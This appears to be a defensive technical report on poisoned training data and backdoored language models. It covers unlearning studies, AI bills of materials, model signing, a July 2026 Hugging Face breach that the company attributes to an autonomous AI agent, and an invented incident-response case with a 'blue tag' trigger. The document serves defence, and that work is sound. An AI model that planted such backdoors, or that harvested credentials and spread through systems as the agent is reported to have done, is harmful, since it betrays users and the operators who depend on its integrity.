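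Starting every shard's model from the same pretrained model reduced the accuracy loss to about two points. Sharding therefore looks more practical for fine-tuning than for training a base model, though any poison in the shared starting model would affect every shard. A company would also have to run 20 models to answer each question. If each shard held data from only one source, its model might do poorly on anything that source didn't cover, which could reduce accuracy further.

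### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples by adjusting the finished model, usually with much less computation than retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods under favourable conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews.

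No method removed every kind of poison, and success on one kind was a poor predictor of success on another. In one attack, 1,250 poisoned images lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. Continued training usually failed, however, against attacks that made the model misclassify one chosen image. Reversing the training steps for the poisoned examples reduced the effect of targeted attacks on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. In the attack on overall accuracy, reversing those steps reduced the image classifier's accuracy to chance.

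The standard test of unlearning checks whether someone can tell from the model's error on an example that the example was in the training data. Most of the methods did well on this test, but a more sensitive test showed that the poison still influenced the model. A good score on the standard test is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is gone, and a developer who buys an unlearning service should ask which attacks the vendor tested it against.

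Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more steps than a small budget allows. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect. Suppose clean data determines only a model's first weight, and the poison has moved its second weight from 0 to 5. More training on clean data may improve the first weight, but it never moves the second back towards 0.

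The researchers tested these explanations on much simpler models, so they may not fully apply to large language models. But the explanations fit the evidence that some backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning, and they suggest that unlearning requires the poisoned examples themselves. A developer who deletes every copy during the clean-up may therefore lose the means to repair the model.

Other research has found cases where unlearning works. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed a simple image backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of the manipulated examples. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more to the unwanted examples than to the rest of the data. This may explain why it succeeded with 10% of the examples identified when retraining failed with 80%. During retraining, the model relearns the backdoor from the remaining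 poison, while SSD can weaken the part of the model that all the poisoned examples rely on.

SSD was also one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and it did not remove their more subtle poison. The two findings are compatible if SSD works mainly on backdoors with a fixed, obvious trigger. Schoepf and Foster improved SSD, reducing the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%, again when the developer has identified only part of the poison. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find the poison before unlearning it.

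*MUBox* (2025) assumed that the developer had already identified the poison and found that the success of unlearning still varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images but not 5,000.

The most encouraging recent results come from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The developer first fine-tunes the model to give a harmless response to a new, known trigger, which may displace the attacker's backdoor. The developer then trains the model to unlearn its response to the new trigger. Across 115 experiments, the fine-tuning alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the unlearning removed almost all of the rest.

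Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. When up to four were planted together, fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them. Unlearning one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others, leaving eight. Since a responder usually can't tell which group a model is in, this is better as a temporary measure than as a reason to end quarantine.

Researchers are trying other approaches to unknown triggers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether unlearning known backdoors can also remove ones with unknown triggers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses weight orthogonalisation, which edits the weights so that they no longer contribute to a chosen direction in the model's internal representation.

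The side effects of a repair are also hard to measure. *TARE* (2026) recommends comparing the repaired model with one trained the same way but without the poisoned data. Researchers can train such a model, but a company that could afford to do so could use it as the replacement and wouldn't need the repair. Most companies can compare the repaired model only with the poisoned one, and the attack may already have changed that model's ordinary performance.

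### The records each repair needs

The choice of repair depends heavily on what the developer recorded before the attack. The costs below are for 250 poisoned documents in a single training pass.

| Repair | Training to repeat | When it is a good choice | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | All of it | The developer can identify nearly all the poison or its source | Stored data, a source label for each example, training code and settings |
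| Returning to a checkpoint | 99.6% if the poison is scattered; 10% if it arrived in the last tenth | The poison arrived late | The order of the data, checkpoints with digests, optimizer states, code and settings |
| Retraining affected shards | All 20 shards if the poison is scattered; one if its source has a separate shard | The developer sharded by source before the attack | The shard and slice of each example, source labels, each shard's checkpoints, code and settings |
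| Unlearning | None, but the tests above allowed up to 10% of the original computation | The developer needs a temporary repair or cannot retrain | The poisoned examples, a clean sample, the current weights and any known trigger |

Each training example needs its own source label. From a list of the datasets in a training run, a developer can learn that a suspect website was included, but not which documents to remove. If a program cleans, splits and combines documents before training, each resulting piece also needs a link to the documents it came from.

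A record of the training data's order lets the developer find the last checkpoint saved before a poisoned document was used. Suppose the first document from a suspect source appeared at step 90,200 and the program saved checkpoints every 1,000 steps. The developer can return to the checkpoint from step 90,000 after checking its digest. Without the record, the developer can't tell that this checkpoint is clean and may have to restart training from the beginning.

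A complete index takes little space. Each document needs 44 bytes: 32 for a SHA-256 digest, 4 for a source number and 8 for a position in the training run. For 260 million documents, the index is about 11 gigabytes. If the program shuffled the data with a recorded random seed, the developer can reproduce the order from the seed, the original file list and the exact shuffling code instead of storing every position. The developer must keep that code because another version may produce a different order from the same seed.

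A developer who deletes the training data once the model is finished saves a lot of space, but can no longer trace a new bad output to a document that wasn't already suspected, and would have to collect the data again to retrain. The index can still show which documents came from a suspect source, and the digests can identify copies of a known poisoned file. Confirmed poisoned examples should go into restricted storage, where investigators can use them for unlearning and testing but no training program can load them by accident.

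## Signed bills of materials for models and datasets

Customers who hear that an attacker poisoned one of the datasets used to train a model they bought need a list of the model's components that their own software can search, and a reason to trust that list. The developer's own index of its training data does not help them. Software companies already exchange software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the packages in a program and the links between them. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets.

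### What SPDX and CycloneDX can record

Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the security nonprofit OWASP. Germany's federal cybersecurity office sets SPDX 3.0.1 and CycloneDX 1.6 as the minimum versions in its SBOM guideline (BSI, 2025). Both have fields for models and datasets.

SPDX 3 treats models and datasets as special kinds of package and joins them with labelled links such as "trainedOn", "testedOn" and "descendantOf". In CycloneDX, as *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for checking these files automatically, sets out, a model is a component of type "machine-learning-model" and a dataset is one of type "data". Here is a short CycloneDX record for an invented customer-service model, with shortened digests:

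```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "support-chat",
      "version": "2.1",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9c1e…" }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "base-b",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e41b…" }]
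        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": { "datasets": [{ "ref": "tickets" }] }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "tickets",
      "name": "support-tickets",
      "version": "2026-03-10",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "07da…" }]
    }
  ]
}
```

The "pedigree" entry gives the parent model and its digest, and the "datasets" entry points to the training data described at the bottom. If `e41b…` turns out to be backdoored, a company that holds this file can find `support-chat` with a text search, but the makers of `base-b` cannot unless somebody has sent them the file. The link is in the child model's record, as it is with Hugging Face's `base_model` tag, so a responder can trace forward only through the records they have collected.

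CycloneDX requires only a type and a name for each component, so a file that lists no parent, dataset or digests is still valid. This helps explain why Erfan and colleagues found well-formed bills with little in them. Both formats let the author mark a set of links as complete, incomplete or unknown, and responders should check for that label before they declare any component safe.

### The G7 and CISA minimum elements

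The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its minimum elements for an AI bill of materials on May 12, 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in the other G7 countries issued the text with the European Commission. It lists 50 elements in seven groups.

| Group | Elements |
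|---|---|
| The bill itself | author, version, data format name, data format version, author signature, tool name, tool version, generation context, timestamp, dependency relationship |
| System | name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input/output properties, intended application area |
| Models | name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input-output properties, training properties, licence, external references |
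| Datasets | name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence |
| Infrastructure | software, hardware |
| Security | controls, compliance, cybersecurity policy information, vulnerability referencing |
| Performance | security metrics, operational performance indicators |

The list has some odd gaps for isolating a compromised component. It has no separate element for a model's parent. Lineage goes under "description", along with the model's capabilities and limitations, so a developer could comply with a sentence of prose that no program can trace to the parent model. The general "dependency relationship" can record that one component derives from another, but the text defines it for software components.

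Dataset entries have no version or timestamp, although model entries have both. The dataset hash covers "the dataset file". For LAION-5B, that would be the list of links, which was identical for two labs that received different images. A careful developer could record the download dates under "provenance", but the text includes no instruction to do so.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a list whose elements are "not mandatory" cannot serve as a minimum. They also find some elements, such as security controls, too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Their own starting list has only 21 fields, but it is better for tracing an attack because it includes a dataset version or date and separate lineage fields for datasets and models.

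CISA and partner agencies from other countries updated the rules for ordinary SBOMs on July 29. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields, which also apply to AI software, but none is specific to AI. The fields now include each component's digest. SBOM authors should also state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld, which helps a responder judge whether pressing the supplier could produce it.

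Under the update, authors should also list every component, including indirect dependencies, so that a recipient can conclude that a flaw in an unlisted component doesn't affect them. Responders need this evidence of absence to clear a system. But it is available only for code, because authors may leave out other files, so a recipient can't infer from an ordinary SBOM that an unlisted dataset wasn't used.

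### How a warning travels through TAIBOM

One organization may collect the data for an AI product, another may train the model and a third may run it. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, proposes a signed record for each part, with links between the records across organizations.

The record for a training dataset contains the dataset's digest, location, licence and time of last access. A "data pack" groups the datasets for one training run. The record for the training code includes the code's SBOM. A "trained system" joins the data pack to the training code and produces the weights. A configuration record links the weights to the system's settings, and an "inference system" joins that configuration to the code that answers users.

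Suppose a company trains one model on two datasets and uses it in two products, each with its own inference code. The links determine how far a warning spreads:

| Subject of the warning | Records it reaches |
|---|---|
| One of the datasets | Data pack, trained system, weights, configuration, both products |
| A package in the training code | Training code, trained system, weights, configuration, both products |
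| The weights file | Configuration, both products |
| A package in the first product's inference code | That inference code, the first product |

Most SBOM tools miss the items in the first two rows. A tool that searches only the finished product for a vulnerable package will not find one that ran during training and affected the weights.

Safronov and colleagues present signed digests as a way to detect poisoning. Digests can expose changes made to a dataset after it was recorded and identify other training runs that used the same file, but they cannot show that the original contents were harmless. The evaluation compares features of different record formats and does not test TAIBOM on an attack.

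TAIBOM also has no procedure for revoking a record, which Safronov and colleagues leave to future work. If a signed dataset turns out to be poisoned, its signature stays valid, and software that checks only signatures will keep accepting it. Until then, responders need a separate list of digests for compromised components that every user's software checks before loading a component.

For very large datasets, the researchers suggest that developers could sign a sample of the data instead of all of it. If the sample covers 1% of the blocks, an attacker who changes one block has a 99% chance of going undetected. An attacker who changes 250 random blocks has about an 8% chance, but one who knows which blocks are in the sample can avoid them. It seems safer to compute a digest of every block and sign the list of digests. At one gigabyte per second per core, a petabyte would take one processor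 core about 12 days, or 100 cores less than three hours.

### Are the older formats as weak as TAIBOM's designers say?

Safronov and colleagues make three main criticisms of SPDX and CycloneDX. Two of them no longer hold, and the third needs rewording.

They say the formats treat datasets as plain files and can't record whether a dataset was used for training or testing. But SPDX 3 has a separate dataset profile, and its "trainedOn" and "testedOn" links record this. CycloneDX can link a dataset to a model through the model card, as in the sample above.

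They also say that neither format can describe the process that turned data and code into weights. But since version 1.5, CycloneDX has had a "formulation" section that records the steps of a workflow with their inputs and outputs. SPDX 3 has a build profile for the same purpose, though its designers intended it for software builds, so a developer has to adapt it for training runs.

The last criticism, that the formats lack signatures and cryptographic links, is not quite accurate. CycloneDX files can contain a signature, and anyone can sign an SPDX file separately. If a signed file includes the digests of a model and its training data, nobody can alter either digest without invalidating the signature. But the formats do not require signatures or digests, and a signed file may still be wrong. Sharif makes a more accurate criticism in an Internet-Draft (a proposal for an internet standard),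 saying that the two formats document lineage without verifying it. TAIBOM has much the same weakness, since a developer could sign a record that names the wrong dataset.

### Letting the training platform write the record

A developer who writes the record can make mistakes or lie. For *AIBoMGen* (2026), Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues at Ghent University and the research centre imec built a training service that writes the record itself. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, and cannot run any other code on the service.

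A worker machine downloads the files, trains the model in an isolated container and records the software environment. It then computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs and puts them in an attestation, a signed statement of how the model was made. It also writes a CycloneDX bill of materials that refers to the attestation, and signs the bill too. Anyone with the service's public key can check the bill, or upload a file to find out whether its digest matches the one recorded during training.

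Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, however long the training lasted. That added 3% to a 13-second job and less than 0.2% to one of nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on a single consumer graphics card. Computing digests takes longer for larger files, but the added time should remain small compared with the training time.

Developers give up a lot of freedom in return. The prototype accepts only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, and developers must wait for the service's operators to vet any custom training script. Few large AI developers would accept that. Other projects use processors that can attest to the code they run, which could allow custom scripts, but developers would need particular hardware and have to trust its security.

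Users of AIBoMGen have to trust the service instead of the developer, and the service has its own supply chain. It scans its containers with Trivy, the scanner that attackers compromised in March 2026. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding digests of the service's own code to each bill. Responders could then find every model trained while the service was running a compromised version.

The service does not check data quality. As its designers acknowledge, a poisoned dataset in the correct format passes every check, and the bill then accurately records that the model was trained on it. The service also does not link one bill to the next. If a developer trains a base model and later fine-tunes it, responders have to match the output digest in the first bill to the input digest in the second. The designers plan to automate this matching.

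### Signing a model, step by step

A bill of materials describes a model, while model signing lets users check that they have received the files its developer released. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that works with any model format. Signing with Sigstore, the system behind keyless signing, goes like this:

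1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of file paths, each with its digest.
3. The developer or the training system proves its identity through a login service. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, it receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model.
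4. The program signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files.
5. It enters the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones.

The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* explains that the user's program first checks the signature, then computes the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. The user also has to specify whose signature they expect, since an attacker such as the Mir2k account could have signed its malicious GGUF models under its own name.

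If an attacker changes a signed model's chat template, the signature check fails even though the weights are intact. The check does not depend on anyone having seen the malware before, so it detects such changes more reliably than a scanner.

If an attacker signs a model with a developer's stolen identity, the signature will be valid, but the public log will contain an entry that the developer did not make. Responders who know when the attacker had access can list everything signed under that identity during that period and ask the developer to confirm each entry. Developers can also sign with ordinary keys or company certificates, but those signatures do not have to appear in a public log.

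The signature does not yet cover lineage, but Maruseac and colleagues plan to add fields for training data and other details. Until then, a developer can save the AI bill of materials in the model's folder before signing, so that the manifest covers it along with the weights.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature detects changes made *after* signing. Any poison or malicious code already in the files becomes part of what the signature covers. LiteLLM's signed October images were an example of this in ordinary software. With a model, there are at least two signing points to consider, because the data and the weights may have separate signatures.

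| What the attacker does | Result of a signature check |
|---|---|
| Poisons the data before the supplier signs it | The data passes, and so does a model trained on it |
| Changes the data between signing and training | The data fails; if nobody checks it, the developer may still sign the resulting model, which passes |
| Replaces the weights after the developer signs them | The model fails |
| Signs altered weights with the developer's stolen identity | The model passes, but the log has an unexpected entry |

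The second row shows why developers should check the data immediately before training and keep the result. A valid signature on the finished model can't replace this check, because the developer signs the model after the damage has occurred.

If the signature still matches and the attacker never controlled the key, responders can conclude that any intrusion that altered the data happened before signing. The delivery digests in the Mercor example set a similar time boundary.

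### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder got into some of Hugging Face's internal systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. From there the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets.

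The millions of people who download files from the site needed to know whether the intruder had changed any of those files. The company said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that its own container images and published packages were "verified clean".

*No evidence of tampering* means that the company looked and found nothing. How reassuring this is depends on where it looked and whether tampering would have left a trace there. Hugging Face used AI agents running an open-weight model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. If the log was complete and contained no changes to public files, that is fairly good evidence that the attacker made none. But the analysis could have missed changes if the attacker used a stolen credential from a machine the log didn't cover.

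*Verified clean* is a stronger claim because it implies that somebody checked the images and packages directly. The check might have involved rebuilding each package from its source code, comparing its digest with a trusted copy, or only scanning it for malware. The July 16 statement does not specify which of these very different checks the company used. Such a check would be much easier for Hugging Face's own software, which it made and has the source code for, than for public models. Hugging Face did not make most of those models and has no independent way to know what their weights should be.

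The company could still compare the public files with backups from before the intrusion to confirm which had not changed. Files that differed would need more work, because many owners update their models every week. If the intruder had stolen a user's access token, a malicious update could look exactly like one from the owner. Only the owner could say which updates were theirs, and the company advised users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

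Outsiders who want to check for themselves need a reference that predates the intrusion and the intruder could not have changed. For a package, this could be the public source code, if Hugging Face also published the digest of each version it had checked and described its method. For a model, it could be the developer's signature, or a digest a user saved when they first downloaded it. Nguyen and colleagues' findings suggest that such references are rare.

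Hugging Face could fill much of the gap by regularly publishing a signed list of the digests of all public files, with other organizations keeping copies. Assuming ten files for each of the site's 3.27 million public model repositories, the digests would take up about a gigabyte, not counting file names. After a breach, anyone could compare the current files with the last list published before it.

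### What EU and US rules require

Neither the EU nor the US has a general rule that requires an AI bill of materials, though the EU's AI Act comes closest. Friedman and Leiserson note that its Annex IV requires technical documentation of a system's software components, training methods, datasets and data provenance, but not a bill of materials. The requirements cover high-risk systems, and developers prepare the documentation for regulators, so a customer tracing an attack may never see it. In June 2026, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) described the Act's parallel obligations as binding "once in effect".

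The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary may confirm that a developer used web data, but it is too coarse to show whether that data included a particular poisoned page.

According to CISA's guidance, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The Act's main obligations start in December 2027, and the SBOM must list at least the top-level dependencies. Many companies that received the malicious LiteLLM releases through another package would not have found LiteLLM on a list limited to those dependencies.

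In the US, the G7 elements and CISA's SBOM update are voluntary. A government agency or company can still require a bill of materials in a contract, and Friedman and Leiserson want to make this routine. Their model legislation would give an official 540 days to settle the minimum elements with industry and researchers. Within another 180 days, contracts for AI systems would have to require a bill of materials with those elements. Even if Congress passed the legislation immediately, the requirement would take almost two years to reach new contracts.

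The memo also proposes a requirement that could start sooner. Contractors would keep an inventory of their software, models, datasets and services that is good enough for "a timely assessment" of newly discovered risks. Customers would not receive the inventory but could ask whether a particular component was in it. The memo compares this to a US law that makes government contractors certify that they do not use hardware from three named Chinese companies.

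### Secrecy, cost and the need to trace

Many of the largest AI developers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets. The mixture of sources can be a competitive advantage, and a detailed list might help copyright owners bring claims. Friedman and Leiserson accept that the most widely used models will often lack this information. They would still keep the fields and have suppliers mark them as undisclosed, hoping customers will start to object to the gaps. CISA similarly allows suppliers to withhold information but warns that customers may treat a bill of materials without essential component data as incomplete.

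The effort required is a more reasonable objection to recording some fields than others. There is no agreed way to describe a dataset's processing history, for example, and a developer who bought the data may not know it. Customers who each demand a different format also create unnecessary work. But digests, versions and parent models are easy to record if software does it during training, as the AIBoMGen tests suggest, and much harder to reconstruct after an attack.

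Customers would rather have the list in advance because each question to a supplier takes time, and a supplier that has just been attacked may be slow to answer. A malicious package can lead to misuse of stolen credentials within hours, as LiteLLM's did in October, so customers need their own copy of the package list. That list also reveals very little about how a developer trains its models. Waiting a day for an answer about a dataset does less harm, because repairing a poisoned model takes much longer anyway, provided the customer can take the model out of service in the meantime. A sensible rule would require full disclosure of packages first and let suppliers answer questions about training data privately.

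Private answers rely on the supplier's honesty. Friedman and Leiserson suggest backing them with contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification. Cryptography could also help, although their memo does not propose it.

The simplest method is to publish digests of the training files instead of their names. A responder with a poisoned file could compute its digest and search for it. This protects private data well, since nobody can work backwards from a digest to an unknown file. But the choice of public data is often what a developer wants to keep secret, and digests do little to hide it, because a competitor could compute the digests of every popular public dataset and see which ones match.

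A supplier can reveal less by publishing a single signed digest of its whole list and disclosing individual entries only on request. Suppose the list is in alphabetical order, and a customer asks about a poisoned file whose digest starts with `7b`. The supplier discloses that the second entry starts with `4c` and the third with `9f`, along with a short proof that both belong to the published list. The poisoned file's digest would have to fall between them, so the file is not on the list, and the customer has learned two other digests instead of thousands. An auditor has to confirm beforehand that the list is in order.

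An investigator's query can also be sensitive. Investigators may not want to reveal which poisoned files they have found, and the organizations that helped LAION could not circulate lists of links to abuse images. Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. The supplier would have to limit who can run these comparisons and how often. Otherwise, a competitor could submit the digests of thousands of public datasets and learn which ones the supplier used.

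All these methods find only exact copies, so a supplier that cleans web pages before training needs to record digests before and after cleaning. A supplier could also leave an embarrassing dataset off the list, and the cryptographic proof would still be valid. To rule that out, someone other than the supplier has to observe the training run or compare the list with the stored data and the training logs.

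## A worked response, from first warning to restored service

Fennimore is an invented company that makes software for firms that repair boilers and household appliances. Its suppliers, models and test results are also invented, but the guidance it consults is real.

Fennimore runs 40 AI models. It buys training data from Tessel, whose dataset RepairTalk collects conversations between customers and technicians from many sources. On Monday, September 14, 2026, Tessel emails its customers that an attacker poisoned a repair forum, one of the sources in version 3 of RepairTalk, between June 3 and June 17.

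Fennimore's internal model registry has complete lineage for 28 of the 40 models, and five of those 28 descend from RepairTalk version 3. It has no lineage for the other 12. Some came with a company Fennimore bought, and others began as experiments by people who have since left.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) contains NIST's current advice on cyber incidents. It covers all kinds of computer systems and describes what a response should achieve rather than detailed procedures, which change too quickly for a fixed document. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, adapts that advice to AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). CISA's AI playbook mainly covers how companies and agencies share information on incidents. NIST's slides, *AI Incident Response*, use the playbook's definition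 of an incident and list compromised models and datasets among their examples.

### Matching the warning to exact records

Fennimore first phones Tessel on a number it already has, because a fake warning would be an easy way to make a company switch off its own products. Tessel confirms that the email is real.

The label "RepairTalk version 3" is too broad to identify which models are affected. Tessel adds conversations every week without changing the version number, as the Croissant standard recommends for live datasets. Two models trained on version 3 may therefore have learned from different data.

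The dates in the warning are ambiguous as well. They could mark when customers could download the poisoned conversations or when those conversations entered the dataset. Tessel explains that 412 of them entered between June 3 and June 17 and stayed until it withdrew the dataset that morning. Anyone who downloaded version 3 on July 10 therefore received all 412, even though that date is outside the range in the email.

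Tessel also sends the forum's source label (`fixit-forum`), a SHA-256 digest of each poisoned conversation, and a few samples. In each sample, the customer mentions a "blue tag" and the technician recommends a fake parts shop.

Nelson and colleagues advise organizations to analyse suppliers' disclosures quickly and to keep data inventories that include classifications, owners and locations. Such an inventory would help Fennimore find its copies of RepairTalk, but the recommended fields do not include the models trained on each dataset. JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* describes other official advice, on AI data security, from May 2025. Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance* reports that this advice emphasizes tracking data lineage, which comes closer to covering those models.

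### Preserving evidence

Before changing anything, Fennimore copies the weights and settings of every model it may have to hold, the training data as Tessel delivered it, and the logs. It stores a digest of each copy where only the response team can reach it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making such copies before containment, and also keeping the model's exact outputs, because a model may not give the same answer twice.

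Fennimore's systems delete training logs after 90 days, so the oldest surviving logs are from June 16, and another day's logs will disappear every night. Somebody has to turn off the deletion on Monday. Keeping the old logs matters most for the 12 models without lineage, because the logs may be the only evidence of how they were made.

If copying will take hours, Fennimore should block the models first. Blocking a weight file doesn't change its contents, but wiping a server would destroy evidence.

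### Why Fennimore holds 17 models

The forward trace from version 3 returns five models. Fennimore can clear the other 23 documented models, because their lineage lists every dataset and parent model and none leads back to version 3. The remaining 12 models are undocumented, so Fennimore has to hold them along with the five, for a total of 17.

Holding only the five known descendants of version 3 would be risky. They make up about 18% of the 28 documented models. If the 12 undocumented models were similar, about two of them would also descend from version 3, and the chance that none did would be (23/28)¹², or about 9%. The undocumented models may well differ, but Fennimore has no reason to think they are safer. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an incident continue unnoticed.

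The Coalition for Secure AI framework's sample playbook for data poisoning would not have found any of the 17. Its only steps are to scan a training file for anomalies and have a person review the results. Tessel could use it to look for more bad conversations, but not to find the models trained on them. A response team also needs the coalition's separate paper on model signing, which covers lineage. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced that paper together with the response framework.

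### Quarantine and fallback

Fennimore computes the digests of the 17 models' weight files and sets its registry, storage and model-loading software to block any file that matches. Blocking by name would have missed a copy of its main chatbot model, Chat, that one product loads under an old name. Servers that have already loaded a model keep it in memory, so the team also has to restart them.

For containment, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests switching to a safe snapshot, an earlier saved version of the model. Fennimore saves a snapshot of Chat every week, but it fine-tuned Chat on the July 10 download, so every snapshot since then may contain the backdoor. Fennimore goes back to the May release, whose training data predates the attack, and checks the file against a digest recorded in May.

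Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise and corruption before restoring them. An August snapshot of Chat would probably have passed these checks because its file is intact and contains no malware, and only its lineage shows that it is unsuitable.

One of the 12 undocumented models picks out messages that may describe a gas leak, and Fennimore has no substitute for it. Staff read every incoming message while the model is on hold. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive and suggest considering how critical each system is. Fennimore applies the same principle within this incident by investigating the gas-leak model before the other 11.

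### What the model registry missed

The registry lists models that teams have formally released, but not every file made from them or all the data they have produced. Fennimore finds five more things to deal with, all of which came from Chat.

| Item | Why the registry missed it | How Fennimore finds it | What Fennimore does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caches | Servers keep local copies of the weights, and a website reuses saved answers | Searches disks for Chat's digest and saved answers for its version number | Deletes the cached weights and all answers from the affected version |
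| Adapter | A sales team trained it on Chat and kept it in a project folder | Searches adapter configuration files for Chat's name | Holds it and later retrains it on the repaired Chat |
| Converted copy | Technicians' laptops use a GGUF version with a different digest | Checks the logs of the conversion program | Adds the new digest to the block list |
| Distilled student | The mobile team shipped it inside an app | Finds 50,000 automated requests to Chat from that team's account | Withdraws it from the app |
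| Synthetic data | A team stored 80,000 conversations written by Chat as an ordinary dataset | Searches request logs for Chat's version number | Blocks the dataset and traces forward from it |

The request logs are especially useful because comparing weights would not have revealed the student. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the model's name and version with each request, mainly so that companies can detect unauthorized models. The same entries show who collected Chat's answers in bulk and when.

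A search of the synthetic data finds 19 conversations that mention a "blue tag" and recommend the fake shop. The dataset can now poison models trained on it, even though it contains none of Tessel's 412 conversations. Fennimore also has to look for training data that Chat filtered or labelled.

### Clearing two of the five

By Thursday, Fennimore has dates and source labels for all five models in the original trace.

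| Model | Link to version 3 | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Trained on a May 21 download | The training files match digests saved that day | Cleared |
| Parts | Trained on part of the July 10 download | Every example has the label of a retailer's help desk | Cleared |
| Chat | Fine-tuned on the whole July 10 download | All 412 digests appear in its training files | Affected |
| Chat Lite | Quantized from Chat | Its parent is affected | Affected |
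| Summary | Fine-tuned from a model sold by another company, Orrin | Orrin's June 8 download contained 96 of the 412 conversations | Affected |

The May download date is convincing for Triage only because the saved digests match the files used in training. If the training program had fetched the data again after a July restart, that date would have been misleading.

The source labels for Parts need a second check because people copy forum posts to other sites. Fennimore compares the 412 digests with the training files, then searches for "blue tag" in case somebody edited a copy, and finds nothing either time.

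Fennimore could not determine Summary's status by itself because Orrin's bill of materials lists RepairTalk version 3 without a download date. Fennimore had to ask for the date and wait until Thursday for the answer.

### Reducing the twelve

The age of a weight file can clear a model even if nobody knows who trained it, because nothing posted in June could have influenced weights that already existed in April. Fennimore's backup system keeps an index of file digests, and staff cannot edit it. The April index contains the current digests of five of the 12 models, including the one that detects gas leaks. That model returns to service on Monday evening. The files' creation dates would have been much weaker evidence, because copying a file can change its date. The index clears those five models of this attack only, and Fennimore still doesn't know what data they were trained on.

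Training logs in a forgotten storage account cover three more models. Two used only Fennimore's own repair records and started from base models published in 2025, so Fennimore clears them. The third model's logs don't mention RepairTalk either, but they show that it trained on the synthetic conversations from Chat. A responder who searched only for RepairTalk would have cleared it by mistake.

A comparison of weights suggests that Kiosk, one of the remaining four, descends from Chat, so Fennimore treats it as affected. Fennimore finds no useful evidence about the other three and keeps them in quarantine.

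| Group | Held on Monday | Cleared | Affected | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known descendants of version 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Models without lineage | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Five models turn out to be affected. The original trace also listed five, but only three models appear in both sets. If Fennimore had held just the original five, it would have kept two sound models offline and left two affected ones in service.

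### Testing and repairing the affected models

Fennimore tests the affected models with 300 varied prompts that mention a "blue tag" in different positions, and with matching prompts that don't. With the trigger, Chat recommends the fake shop 214 times, Kiosk 31 times and Summary never. Without it, none of the models recommends the shop. Kiosk's result is strong evidence that it inherited the backdoor, since an unrelated model would be unlikely to recommend that shop.

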